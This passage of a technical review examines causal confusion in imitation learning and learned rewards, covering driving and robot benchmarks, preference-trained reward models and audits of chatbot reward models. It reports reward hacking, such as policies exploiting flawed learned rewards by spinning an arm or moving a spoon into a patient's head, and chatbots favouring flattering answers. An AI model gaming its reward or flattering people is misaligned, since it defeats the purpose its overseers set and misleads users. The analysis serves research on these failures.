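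In their NoCrash test, the car drives 25 routes, and each drive ends at the first serious collision or when time runs out. The table compares the 10-hour and 100-hour policies, with figures given as percentages of drives.

| Test condition | Traffic | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timed out, 10 h | Timed out, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | None | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
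| Training town, familiar weather | Regular | 83.3 | 87.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| New town, familiar weather | None | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town, familiar weather | Regular | 49.7 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New town, new weather | None | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| New town, new weather | Regular | 56.7 | 42.7 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

Nearly all the harm is in the last two rows. In the new town under familiar weather, the 100-hour policy did slightly better on empty roads and timed out less. The evidence for the large drop therefore comes from one small town under two kinds of rainy sunset. The 10-hour policy's results in that town are also odd, since it did much better in unfamiliar weather than in familiar weather.

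Chance may also explain some of these results. The figures seem to describe one trained policy per dataset size, which Codevilla and colleagues ran through the benchmark three times. When they trained the same network 12 times with different random seeds, they estimated the variation in success rate at 4% on empty roads, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. The 35-point drop on empty roads looks too large to be due to chance, but the drop in dense traffic, from 24.7% to 12.7%, could easily be. The comparison across all four dataset sizes used four seeds per size, which is better but still few for results this noisy.

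The 100-hour policy had also learned to obey more red lights in the training town, where it ran 27% of them, compared with 47% for the 10-hour policy. In the new town with new weather, the 100-hour policy ran 78% of red lights and the 10-hour policy ran 64%, so more careful driving alone can't explain why the 100-hour policy got stuck more often there.

Codevilla and colleagues explain the result by saying that varied demonstrations accumulate more slowly than routine ones. Their own data are an extreme case, since all 100 hours come from a town with 2.9 km of road. At an average of 17 km/h, a car would cover every road about 600 times. This explains why the extra hours stopped helping, but not why they would do harm. If the 100 hours have the same mix of driving as the 10, the car pulls away in the same share of frames in both. The network's visual features may have become increasingly specific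 to the training town, leaving speed as the only input that still resembled the training data when the town and lighting were new. This guess fits the table, but nobody has tested it.

### Inputs that give the answer away

The *Grand Theft Auto V* comparison that de Haan and colleagues reprinted varies the policies' inputs but not their training data. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained each policy on the same 2.5 million frames, about 58 hours, then had it drive in eight unfamiliar places. Some policies also received the car's past positions, drawn onto an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians.

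With the past positions as input, the network's error on held-out frames (which the paper calls perplexity) fell from 0.989 to 0.834. The typical probability it gave to the expert's action, out of nine possible actions, rose from about 37% to 43%. But the average distance the car drove between interventions fell from 268.95 to 144.92. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the overhead view fixed to the north, the error also fell, and the distance dropped from 235.85 to 96.70.

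Drawing anything extra on an image might do some harm. The study allows a check on this because other policies received a road map in the same overhead image. The road map reduced the distance by 19% in one version and 9% in the other, without lowering the held-out error. The past positions reduced the distance by 46% and 59%. Clutter therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the harm, and copying remains the most likely explanation for the rest. The study can't show whether 580 hours would have fixed the problem.

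Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, later found the same kind of dependence in planners that many researchers considered state of the art. These networks take in camera images and output the car's path for the next three seconds. Researchers usually test them by comparing this path with the one the human driver took in nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. This test is called open-loop because the network never controls the car, as it would in a closed-loop test.

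Li and colleagues fed blank images to a planner called VAD but left its motion inputs, such as speed and acceleration, intact. Its average error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. A version with working cameras but no motion inputs did far worse, with an error of 1.25 m. A small network that received only the car's motion and a driving command had an error of 0.35 m.

They also changed the speed input while leaving the images alone, which is an intervention, do(speed). Halving the speed raised the error to 3.19 m, and setting it to zero produced a plan to stay almost still. This is weaker evidence against the planner than it looks, because speed does determine where a car will be in three seconds, and any planner that uses it will plan a shorter path when given a lower speed. The blank images are better evidence, because a sensible driver who couldn't see the road would not plan the same route.

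The shortcut works well on nuScenes because 73.9% of the dataset is driving straight ahead. Li and colleagues added map-reading to a planner that had no motion inputs and found that collisions in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, while collisions on straight stretches rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Averaged over a dataset with so much straight driving, map-reading appears to make the planner worse. Adding another thousand hours with the same proportions would not change that result.

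### From 16 hours to 30,000

Two industrial studies have since used far more than 100 hours of data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) used recordings from NVIDIA's cars in more than ten countries and repeatedly doubled the training set from 16 to 8,192 hours. They left out the car's history because it can predict the future too well, but kept speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so the inputs still indicated whether the driver had just braked.

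Open-loop error kept falling, though slowly by the end. The error in the predicted position three seconds ahead was 0.936 m with 4,096 hours of data and 0.912 m with 8,192. Naumann and colleagues estimate from the fitted curve that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

In a closed-loop simulator, by contrast, the distance the car drove before leaving the road improved up to 256 hours of training data and then levelled off at around 1 km. Thirty-two times as much data brought no further improvement. The test highways had little traffic, and the main task was to stay in lane.

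Other explanations for this result are at least as good as reliance on a spurious cue. The training images came from real cameras and the test images from a simulator, although altering the training images to look more like the simulator's didn't help. The team also made only 2 passes over the largest dataset, compared with 12 over the 256-hour one. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the plateau to covariate shift and suggest adding demonstrations of returning to the middle of the lane.

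Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained on between 10,000 and 4 million short demonstrations, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours. They trained every model until it stopped improving, which avoids the problem of unequal passes. If X is the number of demonstrations and Y the normalised open-loop error, their fit is

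Y = 0.6833 · X^(−0.188)

so each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 12%.

Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as simulations for closed-loop tests and scored the driving on five measures. Navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules rose overall but erratically, which they attribute to causal confusion, among other limits of imitation. They report no test of this explanation. A simple test would have been to change the speed or the two seconds of history that the model receives and check whether it still stopped at red lights.

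Neither study reproduced the decline that Codevilla and colleagues reported. On real and varied roads, more data either improved closed-loop driving or left it unchanged. But both studies confound quantity with variety. Each doubling of NVIDIA's dataset added new places as well as more hours, even though the team kept the proportions of road types, weather and daylight roughly constant. The results therefore give little reason to expect the same curve from 30,000 recordings of one commuter route.

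### Changing the mix instead of the amount

Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that does separate the two. They sorted their demonstrations into 23 types of scene, picked two on which the model did badly, and added demonstrations of those types while holding the total at 2 million. For one type, merging from a side road onto a highway, increasing the demonstrations from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about 25%, from 0.786 to 0.593. For the other, increasing them from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error from 0.788 to 0.529.

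The 1,926 extra merges make up 0.1% of the dataset. According to the overall power law, a 25% drop in the average error would take about four and a half times as much data of every kind. The comparison is rough, because a rare type of scene may not follow the average curve, and all these errors are open-loop. Still, it suggests that a team that knows which scenes its policy handles badly can collect much less driving data.

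More demonstrations did help with types of scene that were missing from training. Zheng and colleagues removed two types, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 demonstrations of the other 21 types, the model did much worse on the missing types than on similar scenes. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on highway obstacles than on some scenes it had trained on. It had apparently combined fast driving from some recordings with slow swerving from others.

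Robot datasets are often much less well mixed. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million robot episodes, combines recordings from many laboratories, each with its own robot, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks occur in the training data, but in different laboratories' recordings, and the policies' behavior seems to have depended on how the scene looked and not on the instruction.

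Xing and colleagues measured how separate these sub-datasets are. Only 165 of 182,158 distinct tasks occur in more than one. Images from different laboratories form clusters that barely overlap, and each laboratory's images vary much less than those in ordinary image collections. They argue that lack of data can't be the problem, because models that answer questions about pictures generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. That comparison is weak, since those models start from image and language networks already trained on far more data, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

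They treat the task as one variable, u, and an irrelevant feature such as the camera angle as another, v. Within each sub-dataset the two are independent. But if laboratory A has its own tasks and its own camera angles, and laboratory B has others, then in the pooled data the angle reveals which laboratory made the recording and so narrows down the task. For two equally large sub-datasets with nothing in common, the strength of this link on a scale from 0 to 1 is

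I(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety within the sub-datasets, measured as the sum of four entropies in bits. If each laboratory has one task and one camera angle, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the link drops to 1/3. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula.

A second result in the paper, that the link disappears when the two sub-datasets share all their tasks and angles, is wrong as stated. Suppose task 1 and camera angle 1 each make up 90% of A and 10% of B, and task 2 and angle 2 make up the rest. Everything overlaps, so the paper's bound gives zero, but in the pooled data the task number matches the angle number 82% of the time, and the link is 0.32. The bound does hold if each shared task or angle is equally common in both sub-datasets. In practice, a few demonstrations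 of the missing combinations would satisfy the paper's condition and leave most of the correlation intact, much as the brake light stayed useful despite being wrong in 1% of frames.

### Testing the link between camera and task

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues trained a simulated arm to move a bowl onto a plate. Half of the training data paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired a different set with a different range. They then swapped the pairings for the test. They used three policies: a diffusion policy without language input, a small model that takes images and instructions, and π0, a large model pretrained on robot data.

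When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied entirely on the angle and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. When the ranges were wider or closer together, all three policies sometimes succeeded. Each task always had 200 demonstrations, so these gains came from variety alone. The policies stopped relying on the angle before they learned the task, so a policy can be improving even while its success rate stays at zero.

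Adding more bowl positions to each half also helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not the diffusion policy. This result is harder to interpret because every new position came with 200 demonstrations, so going from one position to five also gave the policy five times as much data.

Adding variety could also make performance worse. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle, which made the angle a better guide to the task. The small instruction-following model's success rate on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

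They then tried π0 on a real arm. In 20 demonstrations the arm put a tissue bag on a plate in view of the left camera, and in another 20 it put a snack bag there in view of the right camera. Both bags were on the table each time. After training, they paired each instruction with the other camera and scored how far the robot's choice of bag followed the camera instead of the instruction, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

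| Training data | Reliance on the camera | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The new demonstrations with the third object never show the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. They show only that the same task can appear in front of either camera, which was apparently enough. However, they also add data, and the experiment doesn't compare them with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original kind. The generated views partly fill this gap, since they add new images but no new robot movements. The exact figures deserve little weight because each condition had ten trials and human judges scored the videos, but the increase from 20% to 75% is large.

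Xing and colleagues conclude that adding equally fragmented data could make generalisation worse. Their experiments support only the slightly weaker claim that such data wouldn't help, because they never varied the amount of data while holding its fragmentation fixed. They also acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues policies trained on the full collection rely on.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2024 study by Lin and co-workers, varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations separately. Success in unfamiliar settings grew roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same environment, or with the same object, soon made little difference. The study measured overall generalisation rather than reliance on a known cue, but its results are consistent with those of the camera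 experiments.

### Longer histories with more demonstrations

The clearest case of more data of the same kind removing a fault comes from robot policies with long histories. Agarwal and colleagues trained close to 200 diffusion policies, using half the usual amount of data for each task, the usual amount, and double that amount. Besides fitting the square nut, the tasks also included lifting a block and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Long histories didn't harm performance on the lifting task at any dataset size, and the harm on the pushing task shrank as the data grew.

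They also designed a task that needs memory. A block starts on one side of the table, and the robot has to push it to the centre, back away, and then push it back to the side it came from. A policy with a short history can push the block but cannot determine which side to return it to. With half the usual data, policies with long histories did even worse overall than those with short ones, because they often failed to complete the pushes. With the usual amount they succeeded, and the longer history became an advantage.

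Even with the smallest dataset, the long-history policies that finished pushing usually chose the correct side. The policies had learned what to remember but were failing at the pushing itself. In a version where the robot grasps the block instead, half the usual data was enough, presumably because a grasped block doesn't slip away after a small error. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies overfit when data are scarce and then perform poorly in states outside the recordings. If so, more data helped by covering more of those states, and the result is little evidence about whether it would correct reliance on a cue that stays just as predictive in every new recording.

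They had similar success on a real robot with a task adapted from Mark and colleagues, in which the robot scoops marshmallows exactly twice and then presses a button. A policy with a history of 92 steps did well when trained on only 100 demonstrations. Mark and colleagues had found that lengthening the history alone didn't work on their version of the task, though their robot and setting were different.

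Changes to training can bring some of the same benefit as extra demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues trained a single policy on a mixture of short and long histories. When data were scarce, it had 1.25 to 2 times the success of the best ordinary long-history policy. Torne and colleagues had the policy predict 1, 8 or 16 actions including past ones, and success rose as it predicted more. Across six simulated tasks, their method improved on ordinary long-history policies by over 60% on average.

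Predicting past actions may not explain all of the success, because Torne and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then froze it, mainly to save memory. When Agarwal and colleagues reproduced the work, they found that freezing contributed to the success. A frozen image network can't learn new accidental patterns from long histories, which may account for some of the benefit.

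### Model size and pretraining

A larger network can need less data to reach the same open-loop error. When Naumann and colleagues replaced their image network of 11.2 million parameters with one of 24.3 million, about 3,000 hours of data were enough to match the error that the smaller network reached with 8,192 hours. It is unclear whether the larger image network would also improve closed-loop driving. Enlarging a different part of the network, the one that plans the path, did not raise the closed-loop plateau.

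Codevilla and colleagues found that increasing network size helped up to a point. An eight-layer network mostly learned the stretches in which the demonstrator waits at traffic lights, which are the easiest part of the data to fit. Networks with 18 and 34 layers drove better, but one with 50 layers drove noticeably worse than the 34-layer version. A network that is too small may lack the capacity to learn anything except the cue, and one that is too large can fit the recordings in ways that don't carry over to a new town.

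The finding that 10 hours of demonstrations beat 100 applies to one pretrained network in one town. The study's standard network had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Among policies that started from random weights instead, those trained on 100 hours were generally the best, though they still drove worse than pretrained ones with less data. With or without pretraining, cars got stuck more often as the data grew.

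Pretraining on robot data doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid shortcuts either. π0 had been pretrained on a large collection of robot recordings before Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on their 40 demonstrations, and it still learned to follow the camera. It may have resisted the shortcut better than an untrained copy would have, but Xing and colleagues deliberately gave the three simulated policies different settings, so their results can't be compared across models. Training π0 from random weights on the same 40 demonstrations would give a direct comparison, although a model that size might not learn to move the bags at all.

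## Controlled experiments on rewards learned from preferences

A cloned policy reaches unfamiliar states by making mistakes. A policy that maximises a learned reward reaches them more directly, because training pushes it towards the states that score highest. If the reward relies on a spurious cue, those may be states where the cue is strong and the true cause is absent.

Tien and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. Part of the true reward depends on how close the spoon is to the mouth. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line running straight out from the face, with the mouth at 0, so that the spoon's distance from the mouth is |x|. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every recording, x is always positive, and rewards of −x and −|x| rank the recordings the same way. But twenty centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is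 −20 and −x is +20. The network learned something close to −x, which gave a higher reward for moving the spoon into the patient's head, and then behind it, than for feeding the patient.

Adding a few recordings of a spoon behind the head, ranked low, might correct this, but no number of comparisons between recordings of a spoon in front of the face can.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early case from Pong. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played the same volley over and over.

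### Why the correlation breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a general definition of reward hacking. The proxy, a learned or hand-written reward, need only correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, high average speed correlates with short commutes while the cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down once a policy optimises average speed.

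The size of the risk follows from a short calculation. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. If their correlation is r, the proxy P is a mixture of the true reward R and an error E that is uncorrelated with R:

P = rR + √(1 − r²) · E

The error averages zero under the base policy, but a new policy can raise its own average by moving to states where E is high. That average can't exceed √χ², where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. This gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

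true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Suppose r is 0.95 and the new policy spends 10% of its time in states where the base policy spent 0.1%, but is otherwise unchanged. Then χ² is about 9.8, and the proxy must rise by 0.98 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If the new policy spends all its time in those states, the required rise is 9.9 standard deviations. More comparisons from the base policy could raise r to 0.99, which would reduce the required rise to 4.5. But if the base policy never visited those states, as it never visited the space behind the patient's head, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees no improvement at any r below 1.

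One remedy is to penalise the policy for leaving familiar states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this account, gives the weight of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in the states visited worked better than the usual penalty on changes in actions. A related penalty didn't help Tien and colleagues at any of the four strengths they tried. They measured familiarity with a network they trained beforehand and never updated, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that network too.

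The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch on rewards that had been corrected with preferences. These policies performed close to optimally in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

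### Sixty-seven times as many comparisons

To measure the effect of dataset size, Tien and colleagues started with a policy trained on each task's true reward. They recorded it while replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its actions with random ones, which gave trajectories ranging from expert to fully random. They then used the true reward to label the preferred trajectory in every possible pair. They trained a small neural network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to learn a reward from these labels, and trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

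In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, the arm brings food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a given spot on a person's arm. The results are averages over three runs:

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | True return | Success | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% | 82.7% |
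| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% | 97.0% |

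In all nine cases, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the one trained on the true reward. With the largest Reacher set, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4. The bad policies therefore resulted from errors in the learned reward rather than from a failure of reinforcement learning to maximise it.

More comparisons clearly helped in Feeding. This may be because the larger sets included more random episodes in which the spoon strayed to unusual places, but nobody has checked. In Reacher, the return got much worse with the largest set, while the success rate rose slightly. The true reward also penalises large torques, so the lower return may only mean that the arm used larger torques. With three runs per size, this is good evidence that the extra data didn't fix Reacher, but weak evidence that it did harm.

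HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, had a success rate of 39.7% with the smallest set, 64.7% with the middle one and 33.0% with the largest, compared with 86.0% when trained on the true reward. With the largest set, the learned reward was 816 for the good policy and 191 for the policy trained on it. The learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, but reinforcement learning failed to find the better one, so the drop with the largest set provides little evidence about causal confusion. The task is also easy for a reward model, because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

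The 52,326 comparisons in the largest set are all the pairs among 324 trajectories, and the 780 are all the pairs among 40, so the number of comparisons grew 67-fold while the number of trajectories grew only eightfold. Since the labels were exact, each set contains no more information than a complete ranking of its trajectories, which takes about 159 bits for 40 trajectories and 2,240 bits for 324. The new trajectories also came from the same expert at the same six noise levels, so they were more samples from the same situations.

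The way the trajectories were generated also makes high test accuracy easier to reach. The 60 test trajectories form 1,770 pairs. If ten trajectories came from each noise level, 1,500 of those pairs compare different levels. If less noise also always meant a better result, a reward that measured only how randomly the arm moved would get those 1,500 right and about half of the other 270, for an accuracy of 92%, about what the Itch Scratching reward achieved.

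### Extra inputs, larger networks and wrong labels

The reward network for Reacher had 13 inputs, eight of which, including the joints' angular velocities, play no part in the true reward. The policy improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed all eight, and its performance fell almost linearly as they added the inputs back.

With the extra inputs, the robot folded its arm and spun. The network had given angular velocity a small positive weight, which had little effect on the reward in the recordings. Suppose the learned reward were −distance + 0.01 × speed, and distance varied by 0.3 and speed by 5 in the recordings. Speed would then shift the reward by at most 0.05 per step, too little to change many comparisons. But a robot spinning at a speed of 100 would gain 1.0 per step from speed, over three times as much as it could gain by reaching the target.

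Larger reward networks improved performance steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. On the smallest datasets, larger networks did worse.

Wrong labels led to worse policies, and so did adding more comparisons when some labels were wrong. The simulated rater chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most errors fell on pairs of nearly equal quality. About 2.7% of labels (roughly 195) were wrong in the middle set and 2.9% (roughly 1,500) in the largest. These shares are too similar to explain much of the harm, although Tien and colleagues suggest in one place that a rising share of errors caused it. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the harm, since a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%.

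Leaving out inputs that the rater's choices depend on also seriously hurt performance. The standard version of Feeding doesn't include the food's position. With that information added, the robot performed well. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward learned to feed the patient without the food's position, so that input was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

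### Closer to the truth on one set of states and further on another

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC that Gleave and co-workers introduced in 2020. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so 0 means perfect agreement and 0.707 means no correlation. The table converts the published distances back into correlations:

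| Learned reward | Correlation with the true reward on reward-learning data | Correlation on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, some wrong labels | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Feeding, exact labels | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Feeding, all causal inputs | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Feeding, some causal inputs missing | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The larger network fitted the true reward slightly better than the smaller one on the recorded behaviour, but had no correlation with the true reward on the behaviour that mattered. An engineer who compared the two networks on the recordings would have picked the wrong one, even with access to the true reward.

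The reversal for wrong labels is much less convincing, because the correlations differ by only about 0.02 in each column and come from three runs. Apparently the same exact-label reward also has a correlation of 0.97 in one comparison and 0.81 in another, presumably because the policy data differed. There was no reversal when inputs were missing, and a check on the recordings would have revealed the fault.

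### Several faults under one name

Tien and colleagues treat these failures as causal confusion, but the repairs that worked suggest different faults. The term fits Reacher best, since angular velocity isn't part of the true reward and removing the irrelevant inputs largely fixed the behaviour. But the maps of how strongly the learned reward responds to each input came from the trained policy's own episodes, where the arm was already spinning faster than in the recordings. They don't show whether the reward relied on velocity within the recorded range or only behaved strangely outside it. Changing only the velocity, within that range, would show which is true.

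In Feeding, the spoon's position relative to the mouth truly affects the reward. The network used this input but extrapolated its effect in the wrong direction past the mouth, so removing irrelevant inputs didn't fix the error.

Learned rewards can extrapolate badly even when no input is misleading. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a small world of two rooms in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Each position had its own input, so there was no misleading feature to learn. Single networks still gave falsely high rewards in the outer room, which the original policy rarely visited, and some new policies trained on those rewards earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures.

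In another experiment, with HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and gave the policy that generated them up to eight times as much training. That policy improved, but policies trained from scratch on the finished reward did worse. The comparisons had become concentrated on good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that too few were left to guide a policy that was just starting to learn.

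In Itch Scratching, the network seems to have failed to learn a complicated feature. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the information it needed to learn this rule. It still failed with more data, a larger network, exact labels and no irrelevant inputs, then improved dramatically when Tien and colleagues added a single input saying whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that simpler correlations kept the network from learning the rule. That may be so, but a network that can't learn the rule will use other cues whether or not those cues caused the failure.

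### Cues that researchers planted

Experiments with a known cue avoid much of this ambiguity. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks on the exact reward values from an expert's episodes, which provide far more information than comparisons. In a simple gridworld, the learned reward closely matched the true one on transitions from the training environment, but it followed a different rule and gave significantly different values when the environment changed. The problem can therefore arise without comparisons, although they may make it worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* found similar failures in gridworlds when rewards were learned from preferences, with cues such as ripples in a glass of water that the agent carries.

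Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, varied the number of comparisons with a planted cue. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the "Pick" task the larger cube is always red during training and in "Place" it is always blue, and the test swaps the colours. A plain reward model trained on both tasks had the following accuracy on swapped pairs, averaged over three runs:

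| Comparisons per task | Pick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 76.7% |

Accuracy was slightly higher with 2,000 comparisons than with 200 in both tasks, which doesn't support Hwang and colleagues' claim that more samples merely reinforce the reliance on colour. Within each task, size and colour always predict the same preference, so extra comparisons can't show which one matters. Training on both tasks favours size, because it is the only cue that works the same way in both, but the model also receives a description of the task and can learn "red for Pick, blue for Place" instead.

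The cue had a stronger effect when the model received camera images instead of a list of sizes, colours and positions. A model trained on a single task, pulling the larger cube, was right on every ordinary test pair but only 5.3% of the swapped ones. Guessing would give 50%, so this model had evidently learned to choose by colour.

These later experiments also used simulated raters. The 2017 paper compared simulated raters with people, and in its robot tasks human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did considerably better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which happened to help the robot learn to move. A rater's habit of favouring the wrong behaviour would be just as consistent, so more labels from the same rater wouldn't average it out.

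## Audits of reward models and language models trained on preferences

Chatbot developers also train reward models on people's choices between pairs of written answers. These models are usually language models that output a score instead of text. Tien and colleagues deleted their simulated arm's inputs one by one, but a written answer has no short list of inputs to delete, and nobody has planted the cues. Auditors instead rewrite the answer to change one feature, such as its length, and see whether the score changes.

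### Rewriting one feature of an answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the results to weaken it again. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any quirks introduced by rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

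The audit measures skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied both measures to four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to three commercial chatbots that they asked to pick the better answer.

The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was over 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, because people liked the lists too. The chatbots chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of those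 pairs. Similar averages are little evidence that models and people judge individual pairs the same way, since two unrelated coin tosses have the same chance of heads but disagree 50% of the time.

Holding the content fixed is harder with prose than with a dashboard light. In one of the paper's examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. A rater who picks the long answer may want the extra information, so part of what looks like a length bias could be a reasonable preference.

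The measures also handle ties poorly. People could call a pair a tie, but the published formula counts only whether the majority chose the version with more of the feature. If people called every pair a tie, their skew would be zero, and a reward model that chose at random would have a skew of 50% and a miscalibration of 50%. The measures therefore exaggerate bias most for features that people don't care about.

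### How much of the bias is in the training comparisons

All four reward models learned from Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 of these comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

These percentages are associations, P(chosen | list), whereas the rewritten pairs estimate the effect of an intervention, P(chosen | do(list)). The link between lists and people's choices was stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, while the link for jargon was weaker. Lists seem to be a cause of people's choices, and some of jargon's advantage probably came from the good answers it appeared in. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that a feature is more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers, which would also explain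 both changes. The links for length, flattery and vagueness were about the same in both sets.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can magnify small imbalances in their training data. They may be right, but the audit would give a similar result for a model that did not magnify them.

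Suppose a reward model learned the tendency in the training data exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a list would add 0.64 points to an answer's score, because exp(0.64) / (1 + exp(0.64)) is 0.655. On a pair that differs only in formatting, this model would score the list higher every time, giving a skew of 100%. If each rater independently chose the list with a probability of 65.5%, a majority of three would choose it 73% of the time, so the model would have a miscalibration of 27%. Jargon would add only 0.18 points, and the same calculation gives a miscalibration of 43%. The audit records which answer scored higher but not by how much. Comparing the model's predicted probability with the share of raters who chose each answer would show whether the model exaggerates the tendency.

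A small margin can still do harm once a policy trains against the reward, as the small weight on angular velocity did in Reacher. A trait can also become more common without affecting the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends only on a hidden quality of the action, but some actions have a trait that correlates with this quality. During reinforcement learning, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A chatbot could therefore pick up a habit that an audit of its reward model would not find.

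### When a recorded preference has a causal meaning

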